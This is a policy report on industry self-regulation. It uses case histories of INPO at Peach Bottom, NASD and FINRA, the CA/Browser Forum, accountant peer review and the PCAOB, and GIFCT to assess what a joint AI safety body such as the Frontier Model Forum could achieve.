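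In his cover letter to the NRC on 29 January, Austin maintained that Pate had raised no new substantive issues, but he accepted full responsibility on behalf of management and reported that the company had already hired 29 people from outside. Four days later the company announced his early retirement, which an NRC status report described as a response to INPO's letter. In March, the company named a new president and a new head of nuclear operations, both from other employers (Philadelphia Electric Company, 1988), and Everett announced that he would retire as chief executive in April. He stayed on the board as chairman of its executive committee.

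Even then, Peach Bottom stayed shut until 1989, about two years after the order. NRC chairman Zech (1988) required substantial changes at every level of the company before a restart. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988) asked the commissioners to act against both the company and the shift operators.

INPO's letter clearly helped force out the leadership of a large utility, but by then the reactors had been idle for nine months, the NRC had publicly rejected the executives' account, and state officials were contesting who should pay for replacement power. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) had two objections before it to the company's attempt to recover the excess cost. In the condition for keeping a rule, p was fairly high from 1984 on, since INPO knew the plant was badly run, but F was close to zero until the NRC closed the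 plant.

INPO did add a judgement of the company's culture that the regulator might not have supplied. Pate believed that the NRC could accept the recovery plan without any change in the culture at head office. He had people who had run plants and could tell a change of habits from a reorganisation, and he took their judgement directly to the board, bypassing the executives.

### What secrecy cost

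Throughout this time, people living near Peach Bottom had no way of learning from INPO that it ranked the plant in its lowest category. They could read the NRC's criticisms, but INPO's were blunter. Critics of the nuclear industry argued that a private body shouldn't hold such information about a public danger, especially if a government agency relies on its work. Outsiders also can't check whether the inspectors are lenient or whether a company ignores them.

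INPO replied that operators would admit fewer mistakes if their words could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and that visitors from other utilities would soften their criticism. The dispute reached court after Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, asked the NRC for safety-event reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. The judges reasoned that companies that volunteer information may stop doing so if the government publishes it.

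Events at Peach Bottom weaken that reply. Confidentiality didn't make the executives candid with INPO; they withheld the interview files until Pate insisted. The decisive information came from engineers who went outside, and Pate's own strongest move was to let more people read his criticism. INPO can fairly answer that Peach Bottom was an extreme case, and that Pate could write so harshly about named managers only because he expected few readers. At a better-run plant, confidential talk may have fixed problems that nobody heard about, but the same secrecy makes that hard to prove.

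Secrecy also creates suspicion, even where there may be nothing to hide. In September 1988, a letter on Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) letterhead complained to the NRC that the agency seemed to have held several secret meetings with the utility. INPO's argument that confidentiality encourages candour is strongest for interviews and accident reports, and much weaker for a numerical rating. An AI safety body could therefore keep what engineers tell its testers confidential and still publish the rating, perhaps after giving the developer 60 days to fix any problems.

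### How stockbrokers came to need a membership

Brokers had made rules for themselves since 1792, when 24 of them signed an agreement in New York that led to the stock exchange. But many shares traded outside the exchanges, by telephone between dealers, and nobody policed that business closely. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which allowed associations of these dealers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year and remained the only general association to do so.

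Membership was voluntary, but the Act made it financially valuable. Dealers commonly traded with each other at a discount, and the association could forbid members to give that discount to outsiders. A firm outside the association paid the same prices as the public and could hardly make a living by reselling. The discount was a club good in Potoski and Prakash's sense, except that a statute protected it from competition law. Expelled members lost the discount, so expulsion was expensive decades before membership became compulsory.

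Congress then stopped dealers from escaping regulation by leaving the association. From the 1960s, the SEC directly supervised dealers that didn't belong. In 1975 Congress strengthened the SEC's control over the association's rules. From 1983, nearly all securities traders had to belong to a self-regulatory organisation, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market law firm that opposes FINRA's powers.

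FINRA's penalties work because of its membership requirement. Washington Legal Foundation notes that FINRA has limited ability to enforce its fines in federal court, but it can ban a broker who doesn't pay. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) explains that expelling a firm effectively bars it from the US securities markets.

Unlike INPO, FINRA publishes its disciplinary actions. In June 2026, for example, it reported that it had censured an Iowa firm, fined it $150,000 and ordered it to repay customers about $130,000 plus interest (FINRA, 2026). In November it imposed a $3.18 million penalty on Spartan Capital, whose owner received a two-year suspension (Kelly, 2026, *FINRA penalizes Spartan Capital $3.18 million, charges pre-IPO fraud, Reg BI violations*).

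### The missing odd eighths

NASD also owned a market, Nasdaq, which it opened in 1971. Dealers used this electronic system to post the prices at which they would buy and sell each share. They earned the difference, called the spread, and were also NASD's most influential members.

In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* Share prices then moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Christie and Schultz looked at 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares and found that for 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth such as 1/8 or 3/8. Similar shares on the New York and American exchanges traded at every eighth.

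If dealers use only even eighths, the smallest spread is 25 cents instead of 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them straight away would lose at least $250 to the dealers instead of $125. With many dealers competing in each share, one of them should have offered a slightly better price. Christie and Schultz couldn't explain the pattern by the shares' price, size or trading volume. They suspected tacit collusion, though they had no evidence of an actual agreement. Other economists argued that dealers might avoid odd eighths for innocent reasons.

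Those reasons became harder to believe after newspapers reported the findings in May 1994. In a follow-up paper with Jeffrey Harris, Christie and Schultz showed that dealers in several of the best-known shares, including Intel and Microsoft, began using odd eighths almost at once, and that spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. News coverage doesn't usually reduce the costs of doing business so much or so quickly.

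The dealers in effect kept a shared rule very successfully, and the condition from the theory section explains why. Everyone could see a breach on the screen within seconds, so p was close to 1. A dealer gained little from one better quote and had to deal with the same rivals again that afternoon, so g was small and d was high. Dealers who broke the convention got angry phone calls, and others might refuse to trade with them. The 30-day testing rule has none of these advantages.

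In 1996 the Justice Department settled an antitrust case with 24 dealers, and that August the SEC published a report on their association, NASD. The SEC found that NASD had known about the pricing convention since at least 1990 and hadn't investigated it properly. Dealers had too much influence over NASD's priorities and its disciplinary process. NASD had had the legal power to act for decades, so it failed because of who controlled whether that power was used.

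The SEC censured NASD and required it to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement, and to give people from outside the industry a larger role. NASD had already begun moving regulation into a separate subsidiary, as an outside committee had recommended. It sold its stake in Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006. In 2007, the SEC approved NASD's merger with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

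This episode weakens the case for having a joint body police its own founders. Two academics used price data to uncover a problem the association had failed to pursue for years, and publicity alone changed the dealers' quotes before any regulator acted. Published testing dates would let outsiders scrutinize AI developers in a similar way.

### The challenge from Alpine Securities

As FINRA's powers came to resemble a government agency's, its members began to argue that it should be subject to the same limits. The longest-running case began in 2019, when FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City brokerage, of overcharging customers and misusing their assets. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that a FINRA panel found against the firm in March 2022 and ordered it to repay $2.3 million and stop the misconduct. Alpine sued that October.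 In April 2023 FINRA tried to expel the firm through a fast-track procedure, saying that it had violated the order more than 35,000 times and collected over $4 million in unreasonable charges.

Alpine argued that FINRA exercises government power without officials appointed by the president, and that it acts as both prosecutor and judge. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a narrow victory. Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) explains that all three judges agreed FINRA couldn't expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision, but they left the argument about appointments unresolved. FINRA changed its rules to comply, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

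Meanwhile, FINRA's internal appeals body upheld the expulsion under the ordinary procedure. It also cut the repayment to $802,678, according to Shumaker's *Client Alert: FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions*. In July 2025, Alpine Securities (2025) asked the SEC to overturn the decision.

The constitutional questions went back to a lower court, where Judge Beryl Howell rejected seven of Alpine's eight claims in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported that she lacked jurisdiction over the eighth claim, about the right to a jury, and that Alpine would have to take it directly to an appeals court. One of Alpine's lawyers told Financial Planning that Alpine would appeal (*Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

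Howell treated FINRA as private, partly because brokers founded its predecessor "without any government intervention". That description is generous, since they founded it a year after Congress passed a law inviting them to. She also argued that the SEC can change any of FINRA's rules and review its discipline. FINRA's defence therefore depends on two claims that are in tension, that it is private enough not to need presidential appointments and that the SEC controls it closely enough for Congress to have lawfully given it power.

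The Washington Legal Foundation calls FINRA a government agency in disguise, while the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) complains that the SEC barely supervises FINRA's investigations. It describes a North Carolina broker who spent ten years in proceedings over sanctions of about $70,000. Both are campaigning groups, but judges have found some fault too. In August 2026, Mealey's *D.C. Panel Says SEC Must Better Explain Denial Of FINRA Rulemaking Petition* (2026) reported a ruling that the SEC had given only a "boilerplate" answer to a firm that wanted it to abolish FINRA's arbitration rules.

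More cases are coming. In June, an appeals court in another region ruled for the regulators but expressed doubts about the lack of jury trials (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). In October, a broker asked the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's power to impose fines through its own procedure (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026). The government's support is also uncertain. The Justice Department opposed Alpine's petition in 2025, but A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA's Enforcement Powers* read the department's argument as a sign that it was waiting for a better case against FINRA.

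If Congress gave an AI body compulsory powers, a developer facing expulsion could bring the same lawsuit and benefit from the delay. Seven years passed between FINRA's first complaint against Alpine and Howell's ruling. AI developers replace their models several times in that long, so an order to withhold a model would have to take effect at once and be reviewed within days.

### The two bodies on the five tests

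| Test | INPO | NASD and FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Members' practice has changed | Probably, but no comparison group exists | Yes in part, with a serious failure before 1996 |
| Staff run a repeated procedure | Yes | Yes |
| A powerful member has obeyed | Yes, once its reactors were already shut | Doubtful before 1996, mixed since |
| Money and information are independent | Mostly | Not from the largest dealers before 1996, more so since |
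| The body has survived a shock | Yes | Yes, after the SEC forced changes |

American reactors ran better after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. But every utility belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemical plants. The NRC also tightened its rules in those years, and operators gained experience. Visits by INPO and the NRC also failed to catch the damage at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

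FINRA does less well on the third test than its long lists of penalties suggest. In June 2026 it expelled a New York firm with nine brokers. *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (Kelly, 2026) described the firm as already "dead in the water". FINRA does fine large firms, and in 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million. But a large firm can treat a fine as a cost, and FINRA would find it far harder to expel a firm with millions of customers. INPO's best case, by contrast, involved a major utility, whose top executives lost their jobs as a result.

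On the fourth test, INPO benefited from having dozens of members, none of which provided most of its funding. Mergers have since weakened that protection by putting about a fifth of the country's reactors, including Peach Bottom, under one company, Constellation. FINRA is funded by fees and penalties that firms must pay to stay in business. NASD had similar income in 1990 and still didn't act against the dealers, which suggests that secure funding protects a body only if its members don't also sit on the committees that decide cases.

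### Why AI companies can't simply copy either

In the early 1980s, American utilities hardly competed. Most were regional monopolies with prices set by state commissions, so a utility could tell the others how its operators had mishandled the control rods without losing customers. AI developers, however, sell to the same customers, and a frank account of a model's flaws may reveal what the model can do or when it will launch. INPO carried on after some states opened electricity to competition in the late 1990s, which is mildly encouraging. But nuclear plants then competed largely with gas and coal, and INPO's procedures were already nearly 20 years old.

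Fierce competition makes cooperation difficult, but the Nasdaq dealers show that rivals can also cooperate too closely. Companies that meet to agree on safety can also agree on things that benefit them at their customers' expense. A rule that every model must wait 30 days before launch is easy to defend, but antitrust lawyers look for quiet understandings, such as one that nobody will launch before the autumn. Published rules and decision-makers from outside the industry would make such understandings less likely.

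FINRA's authority rests on statute, and INPO's rests on a regulator that could close a plant immediately. The AI companies reportedly want to copy FINRA, but without a law their version would lack an incentive like the Maloney Act's discount for members, and a developer expelled from it could keep selling its model. No law compelled utilities to obey INPO, which might make it seem easier to copy, but it still relied on the regulator's power to close plants. Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO for three years and gave way only when its reactors were idle.

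Both industries also had settled measures of failure. Both sides can usually agree that a reactor shut down unexpectedly or that money is missing from a customer's account. Developers and their critics still dispute which test results predict harm, so an AI body couldn't yet rank its members and expect the lowest to feel ashamed.

INPO's inspectors could judge things that no meter records, such as whether supervisors corrected careless work. Their teams included people who did the same job at other plants and watched it being done, whereas Responsible Care's auditors mostly looked for a system of goals. An AI body could try INPO's approach before it has good metrics, by sending engineers from several developers to observe how a member prepares a release. Philadelphia Electric had no commercial reason to keep such visitors out, but an AI developer would have to let its rivals' engineers watch.

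## Case histories: web certificates, accountants and online terrorist content

Anyone with a computer can inspect a website's security certificate, whereas inspectors have to visit a nuclear plant to judge it. The certificate is a digital file that a website, such as a bank's, sends to a visitor's browser to prove that the site belongs to the bank. A company called a certification authority, or issuer, checks the claim and signs the file. If an issuer certifies the wrong person, that person can impersonate the bank and deceive people who never chose the issuer.

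Certificate issuers and browser makers jointly write the rules for certificate checks through a standards organisation, the CA/Browser Forum. The forum can't punish anyone, yet issuers that broke its rules have lost their business. The professional association of American accountants inspected audit firms for 25 years but missed the trouble at one of the largest. A consortium of technology companies has kept its members together since 2017 with a shared database, while asking little else of them.

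### How the forum makes a rule

Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws*, any voting member can propose a ballot if two others endorse it. Members discuss the proposal for at least seven days, then have seven days to vote by emailing a public list, so anyone can see how each company voted. Issuers and browser makers vote separately. A proposal needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and just over half of the browser makers', and abstentions don't count. If it passes, members get 30 or 60 days to give notice of any patents they want to withhold from the new rule.

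Every face-to-face meeting opens with a warning about competition law. Members may not discuss prices, costs, planned products or customers. This is easy to obey when they are debating how to check who owns a website. AI developers would find it harder, because anyone who knows when outside testing of a model began can estimate roughly when it will launch.

Under its bylaws, the forum has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". Browser makers have that power because each keeps a list of the issuers whose certificates its browser accepts. If a site's issuer isn't on the list, visitors can get a warning or an error page, as Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) explains. Few website owners will pay for a certificate that frightens away their visitors, so an issuer that a major browser drops can sell almost no certificates.

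F in the condition for keeping a rule is then close to the value of the whole business. The chance of detection, p, is also high for many breaches, because issuers record their certificates in logs that anyone can search.

### Symantec and Entrust

In January 2017, a post on a public Mozilla newsgroup drew attention to questionable certificates from Symantec. Two years earlier, Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of all valid certificates. Google questioned the company for two months, and the number of suspect certificates grew with each answer, from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems without proper supervision. Symantec disputed the larger figure, and a certificate that wasn't properly checked may still have gone to the right person.

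Google proposed on a public mailing list to penalize Symantec by having its browser, Chrome, accept Symantec's certificates for shorter and shorter periods, until none could last more than nine months. Google didn't want to reject them all at once because so many websites would have stopped working. Even so, one website owner, who had lost his certificates when Google punished another issuer, complained that innocent bystanders would suffer again.

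Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out the final terms. Chrome would start rejecting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and all certificates from its old system that October. Symantec could have hired an independent operator while it rebuilt its system, but it decided to sell the business to DigiCert, a competitor. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome carried out the plan in stages. Customers got time to switch because Symantec was so large, but the company still lost its place in the market.

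The Entrust case began with a much smaller fault. In March 2024, Entrust discovered that about 26,668 of its premium certificates lacked a required link to a document describing its practices. Forum rules gave it five days to revoke them. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* records that Entrust at first kept issuing the faulty certificates, argued that the missing link had no effect on security, and proposed a ballot to drop the requirement. It later agreed to revoke them, but had revoked only 55 per cent by 1 May.

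Mozilla considered the original mistakes relatively minor and objected mainly to how Entrust had handled them. After similar incidents in 2020, Entrust had promised to revoke faulty certificates on time. Critics on Mozilla's mailing list pointed out that Entrust charged customers extra for software that would have let them replace certificates automatically.

In June, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust's chief executive replied in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024) that the company was disappointed and committed to improvement. A month later, Mozilla announced its own decision in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024), which found Entrust's new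 commitments not meaningfully different from the ones it had broken. In January 2025, Entrust (2025) announced the sale of its public certificate business to another issuer, Sectigo.

The forum played no part in this penalty. In April 2025, five months after Chrome began rejecting Entrust's new certificates, the company still had a vote in the forum and abstained on a major ballot.

The missing link was a fair test of whether Entrust would follow a rule it thought pointless, even if losing a business over it looks harsh. If Entrust wouldn't replace certificates in five days when the fault was harmless, browser makers had little reason to expect better in an emergency. But browser makers hesitate to use a penalty this large, and Entrust kept its place for four years after its promises of 2020. They have continued to use it since. In May 2025, Chrome announced that it would drop two more issuers,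 Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*.

Google also has a conflict of interest, because its subsidiary Google Trust Services issues certificates and Google can decide whether some of its competitors stay in business. Both cases took place in public, and Mozilla reached its own conclusion about Entrust, so abuse is unlikely in either. An AI body could ask cloud companies to refuse models that hadn't had 30 days of testing. But the conflict of interest would be worse, because the largest cloud companies also develop frontier models or have invested heavily in companies that do.

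### The issuers lose a vote they had won

The forum has repeatedly shortened the maximum lifetime of certificates. The limit was once 60 months, then 39, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) reduced it to 825 days. Browser makers wanted a still shorter limit. A certificate records facts that were true when the issuer checked them, but the website may have changed hands since. In 2019, an issuer could rely on a check for 825 days and then issue a certificate for another 825, so a mistake could last about four and a half years.

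Issuers can revoke a bad certificate early, but they don't always do it on time, as the Entrust case shows, and browsers can't reliably check which certificates issuers have revoked. An expiry date is written into the certificate, and the browser enforces it on its own.

The forum voted on shorter lifetimes in 2019 and again in 2025:

| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed limit | 398 days instead of 825 | 47 days by 2029 instead of 398 |
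| Issuers: yes, no, abstain | 11, 20, 2 | 25, 0, 5 |
| Browser makers and similar members: yes, no | 7, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) proposed limiting web certificates to 398 days. It needed support from 21 of the 31 issuers that voted yes or no, and it got 11. Five months later, Apple announced at a forum meeting that, from September 2020, its Safari browser would reject any new certificate valid for more than 398 days, as Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) describes. Apple thus imposed the limit that the issuers had voted down. That May, in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, Santoni (2020), who represented one issuer, was still asking Apple to publish the exact penalty for exceeding the limit.

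Browser makers' votes count for more than certificate issuers' votes. Sectigo's *Root Causes 451* discusses a proposal about another way of checking who controls a website. Several issuers supported it, but no browser maker voted for it, so it failed and went back for redrafting. In practice, issuers can block a rule only if no major browser maker is determined to impose it.

Apple proposed the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), and Google, Mozilla and Sectigo supported it. Six of the issuers that had voted no in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, now voted yes, and three others abstained. By then more websites could renew their certificates automatically, which may have changed some minds. But the issuers also remembered 2020 and knew that voting no might achieve nothing. The vote doesn't show which reason mattered more.

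Issuers did get a gradual timetable. The limit on certificate lifetimes fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in 2027 and 47 in 2029. Taiwan's TWCA, which abstained, thought the last step too drastic and warned that websites unable to automate renewal might give up encryption altogether (statement reproduced in Helme, *Shorter Certificates Are Coming*). The first step has already changed practice. *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* reports that since March 2026 the issuer SSL.com has sold certificates valid for 198 days.

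The CA/Browser Forum has also kept working on its other rules. Its *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) shortened the life of certificates for signing software, and members issued new rules for email certificates in November 2026.

Browser makers could write all these rules themselves, and they sometimes do. From September 2027, for example, Chrome will accept at most two roots per issuer (the master certificates on which its website certificates depend). DigiCert scheduled changes for November 2026 to comply. But the forum is still useful, even to browser makers, because its shared rulebook saves issuers from having to satisfy each browser maker separately, and its discussions let browser makers find out what a new rule would break.

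An AI safety body could copy both the gatekeeper and the expiry date from web certificates. For example, a cloud company could agree to run a new model only if it had a certificate from the body's testers, which would lapse after six months. A developer that put off retesting would then lose its customers without any need for a hearing or a vote. The testers would still need to know what to check, which is much harder for an AI model than for a website's name.

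### Accountants reviewing accountants

Investors can't check a company's accounts the way a browser checks a certificate, so they rely on an outside auditor, whom the company pays. After a series of corporate scandals in the 1970s, Congress considered regulating auditors more closely. In response, the auditors' professional association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set up a peer review programme in 1977 for firms that audited listed companies. A Public Oversight Board, made up of prominent people from outside the profession, supervised the programme.

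Every three years, each firm hired another firm to review it, and the largest firms usually reviewed one another. The reviewers read the firm's quality-control policies, interviewed staff and checked whether the files from a sample of completed audits supported the conclusions. They then issued a report, with a letter about any weaknesses, and an AICPA committee decided whether to accept it. The oversight board's staff checked some of the reviewers' work.

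Firms did follow this procedure for about 25 years. But the reviewed firm chose and paid its reviewer, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. A large firm that wrote a harsh report could also expect a harsh one in return. The AICPA's reviewers never gave any of the largest firms a failing report. INPO also used people from competing companies, but its own staff organised the visits.

Reviewers also skipped audits that were the subject of a lawsuit, because the profession worried that plaintiffs would use the reviewers' notes in court. This excluded the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

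The oversight board depended on the profession for money. In 2000, after investigators found thousands of cases in which staff at PricewaterhouseCoopers had broken rules on investing in their clients, the SEC asked the board to look for the same problem at other firms. The AICPA section that funded the board refused to pay for these reviews.

In 2001, Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, and concluded that its quality controls gave reasonable assurance that its audits met professional standards. Andersen published the result in January 2002, a month after its client Enron went bankrupt. The review hadn't covered the Enron audit. About a week after publishing the result, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed a large number of Enron documents.

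Deloitte could reasonably say that one disastrous audit doesn't prove that a firm with thousands of clients has poor controls. But Andersen had also agreed, in June 2001, to pay the SEC $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, which had greatly overstated its profits. A reviewer whom Andersen hadn't chosen would have had good reason to look harder.

A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and that August the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

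Firms carried out peer reviews faithfully, but the reviews did not serve their purpose. A count of completed reviews would have shown a perfect record every year until the collapse.

### The board that replaced peer review

In January 2002, the SEC's chairman announced plans for a new supervisor without consulting the Public Oversight Board, and the board's members voted to dissolve it. That July, after an even larger accounting fraud at WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously. The law moved the inspection of listed companies' auditors to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the SEC oversees. The AICPA still runs peer review for firms with other clients.

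Congress had concluded that auditors shouldn't choose, pay or outnumber the people who judged them. The PCAOB has five full-time members, and only two may be certified accountants. Its money comes from fees that the law imposes, mostly on listed companies. Every year its own inspectors visit the firms with more than 100 listed clients, and they visit smaller firms at least every three years. The inspectors choose which audits to review. The board can fine a firm or ban it from auditing listed companies.

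Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. They pick many audits because they are risky, so these figures overstate how bad the average audit is. But the figures do show that inspectors can find many problems when the firm being inspected doesn't choose the inspectors.

There is some evidence that inspections change auditors' behaviour. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Some of their home countries didn't let the PCAOB inspect local auditors. Auditors who were open to inspection were more likely than those who weren't to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways, but this is a better comparison than anyone has for INPO.

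Inspections also gave firms a reason to cheat. Between 2015 and 2017, with help from former and current PCAOB employees, people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and improved some of the files beforehand. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle this and a separate matter of cheating on training exams. An AI developer could similarly improve a model's answers if it learned its testers' questions in advance, perhaps by hiring one of the testers.

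The PCAOB's authority comes from a statute, so politicians can weaken it. In 2010, the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must be free to remove the board's members, and the SEC has since replaced the board's leadership after changes of government. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's rules kept the measure out of the final budget law. The PCAOB therefore entered 2026 as a separate inspector with its legal powers intact, but the SEC had approved a budget for it about 9 per cent below the previous year's. In January 2026, the SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members.

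### A shared list of fingerprints

In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database to help them remove terrorist images and videos. The four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in June 2017. Governments were threatening them with new laws, and a video that one service removed could reappear on another within minutes.

The database stores hashes of terrorist images and videos, not the files themselves. A hash is a short string of digits that identifies a file, like a fingerprint. When a member finds a terrorist image, its software computes the hash, and other members compare the hashes of new uploads with those in the database. Facebook's PDQ software, for example, describes each image with 256 ones and zeros. If two hashes differ in about 31 digits or fewer, a company can treat the images as copies, so slightly cropping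 or brightening a picture usually won't disguise it. Each member decides for itself what to do about a match.

The arrangement is what economists call a club good. A company that contributes a fingerprint loses nothing by sharing it, and in return gets thousands that its own staff didn't have to find. Small websites without a team of terrorism experts gain the most. Members therefore have a reason to stay even if nobody would punish them for leaving.

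On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, but the other 300,000 got onto the site before they were removed. Users had edited the video so many times that Facebook identified more than 800 visually distinct versions.

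The attack led governments and companies to sign the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments on terrorist content. GIFCT's members agreed on a protocol for sharing fingerprints quickly during an attack, and they also agreed to make GIFCT an independent organisation. It became a nonprofit with its own staff, and in 2020 it hired its first executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, a former head of the US National Counterterrorism Center. But the founders kept seats on the board that ran GIFCT, while officials, academics and campaigners sat on a committee that could only give advice.

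To join, a company has to ban terrorist content in its terms of service, have a way to receive and act on reports, publish regular transparency reports and commit itself publicly to human rights. It must also be willing to work on technical solutions and support civil society groups. These rules screen out companies that won't promise to act, which makes adverse selection less likely. However, they mostly concern policies and reports. They don't set a maximum time for removing a video or a minimum share of copies to catch, so a company can qualify even if it removes videos slowly or misses many copies.

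Critics worried more about members removing too much. In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek warned that companies could make decisions about speech together while the public couldn't tell which of them was responsible. Outsiders can't search the database, so they can't check whether it includes news footage or evidence of war crimes. One company's mistake can then spread to others. GIFCT publishes totals by category, but the totals don't show whether the labels are right. The largest category, material that glorifies terrorist acts, is also among the hardest to define.

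GIFCT has since commissioned an outside human rights assessment and added new kinds of material to the database, such as attackers' manifestos. It can't easily publish the images, because many are illegal and terrorists could use the list to learn which ones get through, but it could let independent researchers check a random sample in private. A joint AI body would have the same problem with a database of prompts that make models give dangerous answers, and could solve it the same way.

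By 2025, GIFCT had more than 30 members, including Amazon, Discord, Pinterest and Zoom. It still ran the database and the emergency protocol, and it funded academic research on extremism. It also kept operating after Elon Musk bought Twitter, one of its founders, in 2022. Musk cut the staff who dealt with harmful content, and GIFCT had no power to make the company rehire them. The company, now called X, reportedly gave up its GIFCT board seat in 2024.

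## What the existing AI industry bodies have done

In July 2023, President Biden met seven AI companies to ask for voluntary safeguards on their products. A week later, four of them (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded the Frontier Model Forum, as AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023) reported. Like GIFCT, the forum began when governments were pressing technology companies to act. Its three tasks, none of which involves making members do anything, are to identify good safety practices, support research, and help companies and governments share information about the risks of frontier models.

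### Members, directors and money

Amazon and Meta joined the forum in May 2024. It still had six members in June 2026, according to its executive director's statement to a congressional subcommittee, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. A model counts as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can be some way behind the leaders and still join. Applicants must also publish guidelines for assessing and reducing the risks of their models, support outside evaluations, and have a review process that could delay or suspend a launch. These safety conditions should keep out companies that have made no preparations. But they apply to applicants, and the forum has published no procedure for checking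 members after they join or for expelling one.

Each member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director. Judging by their titles in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, most of the six directors work on policy or public affairs. For example, Anthropic appointed its head of global affairs, and OpenAI appointed its head of national security policy. Directors in these roles can speak for their companies in Washington, but they would probably need a colleague's consent to delay a launch.

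The founders of the Frontier Model Forum had also planned an advisory board drawn from "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", a promise that still appears in the forum's *Our purpose*. When the forum later described its governance in *Our mission*, it mentioned only the executive director and a board of members' representatives.

Siviq, a website that republishes the tax returns of American nonprofits, has the forum's return for its first year, which ended in June 2024. Members paid $2 million in fees, and the forum spent about half of it. Legal fees came to $202,000, half of what the forum spent on staff, which suggests that rivals need a lot of legal advice before they can safely talk to each other. The return lists one employee and five voting directors. It counts four of the directors as independent, which under American tax rules mostly means that the forum didn't pay them. All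 four worked for member companies. The forum had no independent audit or whistleblower policy at that point, though it was very young and may have added both since.

The Frontier Model Forum's annual report gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Those totals would match fees of $500,000 from each of the four founders in 2024 and from each of six members in 2025, although the forum doesn't publish what each member pays. New members must promise financial support for at least three years. If the founders accepted the same term in July 2023, they have been free to stop paying since the summer of 2026.

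### Reports, ratings and grants

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports published by the end of July 2026. They cover subjects such as testing models for biological risks, securing AI agents and working with outside assessors. Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in the title. This caution suits a young science, but it makes the briefs hard for members to violate. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) similarly outlines members' current approaches and leaves the question of how much risk is acceptable to further work.

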